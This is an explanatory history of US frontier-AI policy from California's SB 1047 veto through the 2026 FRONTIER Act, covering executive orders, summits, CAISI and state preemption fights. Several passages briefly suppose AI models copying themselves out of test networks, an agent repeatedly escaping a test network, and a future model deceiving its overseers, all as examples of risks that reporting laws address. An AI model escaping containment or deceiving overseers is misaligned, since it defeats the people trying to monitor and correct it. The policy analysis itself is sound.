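The Democratic members of Congress Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) had better arguments. They wrote that the standards and tests the bill relied on hardly existed yet, and that the bill would push developers to keep their models closed. The second point had some merit, because the ban also applied to many modified copies, so a developer that published its weights would have had to take reasonable care over changes it could not see. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians could still download it. Bengio and colleagues had already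 responded to the claim that startups would leave the state by pointing out that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. It would therefore have reached any large company except a foreign one with no business in the state.

### The veto of 29 September

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he rejected the bill for three main reasons.

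Newsom's first objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right that the bill left this gap. A state agency could adjust the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so the bill would never have covered a biology model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. Executive Order 14110 had set a lower threshold for such models. But the gap is a reason to extend the bill, and extending it would have brought in smaller companies and further hindered innovation, which Newsom also worried about. Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

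Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This objection makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring, where the danger depends on the use, but much less for catastrophic misuse, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window. The duties did apply to a large model however customers used it, but the developer would mostly perform them once per model, at a cost that was probably small compared with $100 million. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up the duties as mostly having a policy, publishing it and following it.

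Newsom's remaining reason was a lack of evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Wiener called any such suggestion "patently absurd" and pointed to the leading researchers who had helped write the bill, but their standing does not answer Lofgren and Eshoo's objection. Without agreed tests, a judge would have had trouble deciding which risks were unreasonable. Anthropic's letter offers a better reply, which is that the bill let companies choose their methods and change them as the science improved. The lack of evidence is therefore a stronger argument against the ban on release than against the protocols and audits, which would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

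The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop safeguards. A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that left out the vetoed bill's ban.

### The promise to repeal the federal order

By then the federal order had become a campaign issue. In December 2023, weeks after Biden signed it, Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They made no exception for the reports on frontier models. A year earlier, the Republican senator Lindsey Graham had supported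 a federal AI agency.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, blamed Biden for ending progress towards a bipartisan law. In a statement reproduced in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that issuing such a sweeping order without Congress had "politicized this issue". The timing of Trump's promise fits this account. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models in the five months between the Altman hearing and the order, so there was probably little progress to end. The promise also carried little electoral risk because, as Fortune (2024) noted, AI was not yet a top concern for voters.

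### Whether political will was already falling

Political will for binding AI safety rules clearly declined among Republican leaders. The California votes suggest a smaller decline elsewhere. Opposition in the state Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the bill had been weakened. The May vote may have overstated support, since senators often let a bill go forward while its author is still negotiating. Thirty of the 40 senators still voted for the bill in August, which was more than any American legislature had done in 2023 to restrain frontier models through regulation.

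Officials' statements about the danger hardly changed. Newsom acknowledged the risk of catastrophe in his veto message, and the companies promised more at Seoul than they had at the White House. But the moratorium and the licensing agency proposed in 2023 never came to a vote in Congress, whereas SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become a law that could delay a major company's product. While Biden was still president, eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. The will to impose such a restriction may not have fallen very far, because it had probably never been strong among the people with the final say.

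The strongest American proposal had already failed when Trump won in November, but his victory threatened the one binding duty in force, which required companies to report on their largest models. That duty rested on an executive order he had been promising for eleven months to cancel.

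## 2025: The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the Paris summit

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than fifteen months after Joe Biden had signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order took up one line, 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening section condemned diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI.

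Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. Agencies that could not finish this immediately had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The order placed no duty on AI developers and did not mention catastrophic risk.

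Days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of AI data centres. Trump's first round of revocations left it in place, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reported that Trump did not seem familiar with the order but thought it sounded like something he would like.

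### What ended and what survived

Revoking an order withdraws the president's instructions but does not automatically undo what officials have already done under them. The main parts of the 2023 programme therefore had different outcomes.

| Part of the programme | What happened to it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on large models and computing clusters | Ended on 20 January 2025 | The revocation order |
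| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule | Lapsed before it became final | No separate act; the order behind it was gone |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name, with new tasks, from June 2025 | An announcement by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued, on new terms by May 2026 | Negotiation with the companies |
| Finished reports and technical guidance | Mostly stayed available | None needed |
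| White House memoranda on agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Gave way to new memoranda in April 2025 | Executive Order 14179, then the White House budget office |

Commerce had implemented the reporting requirement through a mandatory survey. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), it sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the relevant models. The answers were confidential, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how these exchanges had worked.

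The legal power to conduct the survey remained after the duty ended. Commerce drew that power from the Defense Production Act and an older order, Executive Order 13603, which delegates the act's powers to departments. Trump left both in place. His Secretary of Commerce could have sent the same questions to the same companies the following week, so the change on 20 January was in what information the president wanted.

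The proposed rule would have made the survey recurring. Each quarter, a company would have emailed Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

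Public comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the revocation halted the rulemaking and the requirement to submit test results. If Commerce had finished the rule that winter, the new administration could not have removed it simply by revoking the order, but Congress could have cancelled a rule that late under the Congressional Review Act. To avoid that risk, Commerce would have had to finish the rule by about the summer of 2024, but it only published the proposal in September.

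Revocation threatened the order's guidance less than its reporting duty, because nobody had to keep enforcing the guidance. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told the Inquirer that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". This was largely true of the reports that agencies had written, and of documents such as the safety institute's draft guidance for developers, which NIST listed in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The reporting duty was an exception, because its value depended on companies reporting future training runs.

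Executive Order 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise Biden's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* records that the replacements came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late. They set rules for federal agencies and did not affect whether a company could train or release a frontier model.

### Paris: from safety to action

Three weeks after the revocation, the new administration took its policy abroad to a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France organised it, with India as co-chair, as the next in the series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, but called it the AI Action Summit. The programme covered work, culture, innovation, AI in the public interest, and trust, with safety mainly under trust. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

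In some ways this answered the critics of 2023 who had accused governments of worrying about distant catastrophes and neglecting present harms. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, called for wider access to the technology in poorer countries, markets not dominated by a few companies, and attention to AI's effects on jobs and the environment. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It did not set the shared risk thresholds that ministers had agreed at Seoul to work on, or call for any new restraint on frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

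Vice President JD Vance told the summit on its second day that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised European rules that made work harder for American technology companies. He also argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether those rules would serve the public or the company. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made much the same argument in 2023, but Vance was presenting it as American policy. He accepted that some safety concerns remained valid but wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity.

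About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the European Union, signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The American delegation gave no formal explanation at the time, though Vance's speech came closest to one. The British government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. It denied following Washington, and it signed separate Paris documents on sustainability and cybersecurity.

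The two governments' stated objections were nearly opposite. Vance thought governments were too eager to regulate, while the British complained that the text was vague about governance and weak on security. The British reason is hard to take entirely at face value, because the Bletchley Declaration, which the United Kingdom had written and celebrated, was also vague about governance. But it dealt directly with dangerous models, and the Paris statement mostly did not. The British concern with security was also consistent with the government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, announced three days after the summit.

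The turn extended beyond the United States and Britain. In the same week, the European Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that no statute prevented. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

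The tasks listed below that complaint were less of a break with the past. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour, and be the industry's main point of contact in the government.

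Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

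The evidence suggests that the government continued to test AI models for weapons and hacking risks after the revocation. Its access to frontier models also widened, although the administration opposed regulating them. In August 2024 the original institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what a model could do if a user got past its refusals.

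Carvao's reading fits the rest of the list better. A tester can show today that a model helps with a known chemical weapon, but showing that a future model will deceive its overseers is much harder. Lutnick's statement did not mention loss of control, which Biden's order had covered. CAISI also had to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is in tension with testing, because a finding that an American model was dangerous would help any foreign government that wanted to restrict it.

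Companies could still decline to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the original agreements did not require the government to publish test results and did not cover every frontier developer.

### America's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*. In a copy posted by Chiang, a footnote in the plan's introduction cites Vance's Paris speech. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* said the plan made it clear that beating China in AI was the administration's top priority.

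Much of the plan was deregulatory. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told agencies to find and remove rules that needlessly hindered AI, and called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. It also proposed limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome AI laws. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk framework, although CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* noted that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation. The plan left the choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping them closed "fundamentally up to the developer".

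Yet the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* took several frontier risks seriously. Under a heading that called for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", it warned that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because American models were ahead, it said, any dangerous capabilities found in them would show what adversaries would soon have. CAISI was to lead the evaluations with the models' developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons, and the government was to recruit leading AI researchers to do the work.

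The plan also conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood" and that experts often could not explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to understand models, control them and make them harder to manipulate. Most of these passages would have fit in a Biden administration policy document.

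The plan placed no duty on the companies that built the models, and its section on biological risk shows that this was a choice. Laboratories with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. The plan called for enforcing this requirement on the grounds that voluntary assurances were not enough, but it relied on voluntary cooperation from the developers whose models might help someone design the DNA.

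### New Delhi and the course of the summits

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits through skills, scientific cooperation and wider access to computing power and data. It also supported safe and trustworthy AI, but its initiatives were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no such governance, so the United States could still endorse it.

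| Summit | Main requests to states | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Recognise catastrophic risk from frontier models and support research on it | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Widen access to AI and attend to markets, jobs and the environment | Did not sign | Did not sign |
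| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share skills, tools and access to computing, voluntarily | Signed | Signed |

No summit asked states to pass binding rules on frontier models. Seoul came closest, since governments that agreed on a threshold for intolerable risk would have had to explain why they let companies cross it. The later summits included more countries and subjects but did not finish the work on thresholds. An Indian or Kenyan official might reasonably argue that access to AI matters more to most people than the release policies of a few American companies. That is a good reason to discuss access at summits, though governments could have discussed thresholds too.

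### Correction or loss

Trump says the revocation corrected a serious mistake. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order published in the Federal Register, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in 2024 that heavy regulation would hold America back while China pressed ahead.

The order's effects on frontier developers do not support so strong a charge. It could not stop a training run or a release, and Commerce estimated the burden at two months' work for one employee, which is tiny for a company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Even ten times that burden would not have paralysed such a company. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, told the Inquirer that the order had "a lot in it", but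 declined to name anything harmful. Some of the order's other provisions may have cost more, but they mostly gave work to federal agencies.

The better arguments against Biden's order were reasons to ask Congress for a proper statute, or to oppose a licence if someone proposed one. They do not explain why the government was better off knowing less about the largest training runs. The Action Plan said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection to what reporting might lead to. The worry was not absurd, since Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. The order's legal basis was also strained. The Defense Production Act concerns national defence, so Commerce had to justify collecting safety tests by explaining that military suppliers needed to know which models they could rely on. Congress had never debated using the act this way.

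Critics argued that the revocation removed the only federal tool covering frontier training runs. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described it as reversing the infrastructure Biden had created for testing frontier models. That slightly overstates the damage, because the AI Safety Institute and its agreements with companies survived. But the agreements mainly gave officials access to models that companies chose to share, whereas the order's mandatory reporting had also covered training plans, computing clusters and security. No other federal law filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI's development or use.

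Biden's order required companies to give the Commerce Department test results for new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as a finding that a model had copied itself out of a test network. After the revocation on 20 January 2025, companies could withhold these results from the federal government unless they had agreed to share them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told IAPP that the country was in "a live experiment" to see whether companies would adopt safeguards voluntarily, as they had said they would.

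The country lost little oversight at first, because hardly any model exceeded the threshold in 2024 and the duty had mostly produced information about companies' plans. The loss grew soon after the revocation, when companies began to release the models that the duty was written for. Within six months, xAI released Grok 4, which outside researchers estimated had taken several times 10^26 operations to train.

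## The federal attempt to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he ended the only federal duty aimed at frontier developers, but states could still write their own rules. California and New York enacted safety laws for frontier models later that year, and Illinois followed in 2026. Trump and his allies in Congress tried to block such laws, at first without offering federal rules in their place. By December 2026 Congress had passed no bill to block them, and the Democratic sponsor of the leading bill was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

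### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", so courts will not enforce a state law that conflicts with one. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a certain subject. Courts sometimes find preemption that Congress did not spell out, either because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or because federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. Congress must act within its constitutional powers, but its power over interstate commerce easily covers AI models that companies sell nationwide.

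A preemptive federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If it gave companies 15 days to report a serious AI accident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

A president cannot cancel state AI laws by executive order, because neither the Constitution nor Congress has given presidents that power. The president can have the Justice Department sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Federal agencies can withhold grants from a state, but only on conditions that Congress has allowed. They can write regulations that preempt state law, but only where Congress has given them authority over the subject.

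### The laws at stake

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
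| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report to a new state office | 72 hours for a safety incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Developers and users of AI that helps decide on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, at any level of computation | Take reasonable care against discrimination; assess systems yearly; tell the people affected | 90 days after discovering discrimination | $20,000 per violation | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |

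Neither frontier law holds back AI development. New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047 in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before signing the act that December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across the states, the most demanding proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

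SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow, covering a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A company whose network-maintenance agent broke out of a test network and hurt nobody would probably have nothing to report to the state under that heading. The company's framework must explain how it assesses such risks, but it can be brief. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that xAI complied with a bare-bones document written in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

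The Colorado act addressed unfair decisions about individuals, not catastrophic risk, but the Trump administration made it the main example in its case against state regulation.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But such bills may contain only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants.

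Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and performers' voices and likenesses, then withdrew her support. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, she forced a vote on removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

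That count exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But the collapse of the five-year compromise showed that the moratorium's supporters could not find even a simple majority for blocking state rules without federal rules to replace them.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Unlike the budget bill, it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that some Republicans also wanted to keep state laws that protected children or prevented fraud. The leaders dropped the measure in early December.

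### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365. In it, he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes," argued that some states regulate beyond their borders, and claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the list would lose access to a federal broadband programme's money for purposes other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider withholding other grants unless states agreed not to enforce those laws.

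Two independent regulators also received tasks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It is doubtful that Congress has given that commission authority over AI models, since the commission mainly regulates communication by wire and radio.

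The order acknowledged that a lasting solution required a statute and directed White House advisers to draft one. It told them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety or on states' own use of AI, or most rules on data centres. These exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over state laws on those subjects.

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC calling the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed the framework's urgency. The framework itself has no legal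 force over states, and Congress did not enact it.

### Colorado, Minnesota and the FTC

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act, with reservations, in May 2024, and the state's legislators struggled with it from then on. In August 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued over the act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on those suits, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

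The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Colorado had begun retreating months before Trump signed his order. The federal government also did not get a ruling it could use against another state.

Seven weeks later, on 1 July, the FTC proposed its policy statement, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order. The statement singled out the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC argued that a law like Colorado's conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

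EPIC's claim is too broad, since a valid FTC regulation can override a conflicting state law. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and judges need not accept it. The theory also fit the Colorado act poorly, since the act required reasonable care, assessments and notices, but not deception. It would be even weaker against SB 53, which does not regulate a model's answers.

The task force's other known target, a Minnesota law, had even less to do with frontier safety. The law bans technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months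 to sue and faced no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed on 4 September.

At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would produce a court ruling on preemption before Congress wrote a statute. A challenge to SB 53 would probably rest on free speech, because Trump's order specifically targets laws that compel companies to disclose information. That argument has some support from a 2024 ruling, in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. California has a better, though not certain, case for SB 53 because the results of safety tests are more factual than a company's definition of hate speech.

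### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that proposed a different bargain. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in exchange, create federal safety duties. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back a bill.

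The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, its own statute and authorised $100 million a year for it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts CAISI's existing appropriation at $15 million.

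Much of the dispute concerned the phrase "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", which describes the state laws that Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would preempt. The bill would leave general laws and rules about deployed systems in place. Bullock thought the exchange would be very reasonable if the phrase covered only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he doubted that courts would read it so narrowly.

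Bullock's reason was that judges look at what a law does as well as what it claims to regulate. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that California could not get around it by banning the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. By the same logic, a state rule about chatbots in use might be invalid if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. This might put some child-safety laws at risk. Under the draft, development also included deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, so states could not have enacted another SB 1047 during the three years.

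The draft did not provide a federal check to make up for this. An auditor could find a company's precautions inadequate, but Bullock found no clear rule requiring the company to fix them. The audit section would also have expired after three years. If Congress failed to renew it, the audits would have ended, and the states would have lost three years in which to develop their own.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Safety groups also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling.

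### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. The bill has three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
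| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed auditor judge whether precautions are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

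Unlike the June draft, section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and can last 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

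If an auditor decided two weeks before launch that an agent's escapes posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then stop the launch at once, whereas SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to persuade a judge first. But the Secretary would not have to act, and three unexplained escapes from a test network might not meet the definition of such a risk. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds, so nobody else in the federal government could step in if the Secretary refused.

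Coverage could also shrink over time. The bill lets officials raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The preemption clause is narrower than the June version's. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children and control over government purchasing. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that had objected to the June version.

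The clause still leaves two uncertainties. First, a company might dispute whether "new" obligations include those already in SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but judges give most weight to the statute's own words. Second, it is unclear whether a state could ban the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The clause forbids states to require certification or approval before release, which rules out a licence, but an outright ban is not obviously a form of disclosure, auditing or reporting. A company would no doubt argue that such a ban conflicted with section 8.

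The new version also dropped the three-year limit on preemption. ARI, Carson's group, objected that this would restrict the states permanently. It credited the sponsors for the power to halt deployment, but objected that developers would still be the first to decide whether to release a risky model, by weighing its benefits against its dangers.

### One national rule or state authority

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but they cover many subjects and very few regulate frontier models.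 The disclosure rules for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois are almost identical, so a company can probably reuse most of its documents. For now, the patchwork of state laws is a stronger argument for preempting differing hiring laws than for preempting SB 53.

Bullock's argument from expertise is a stronger case for federal rules. The Illinois law requires audits, but it lets companies choose and pay their auditors and does not explicitly authorize any state agency to write detailed rules. Auditors may therefore compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove auditors who approved everything. Obernolte and Trahan add, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the risks cross state lines.

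These are good reasons for Congress to act, but not necessarily for it to stop the states. A federal agency can license auditors while California keeps its own reporting duty. The benefits also depend on officials who want the system to work, and Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If federal law barred states from setting stricter rules, the whole country would depend on his department's judgement.

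The main argument for state authority is that states have passed laws, while Congress has not. Bullock expects that the dangers will become harder to deny as models improve, and that states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Even three years of preemption would block those laws that regulate model development. Congress might also leave its own framework unchanged long after it was out of date.

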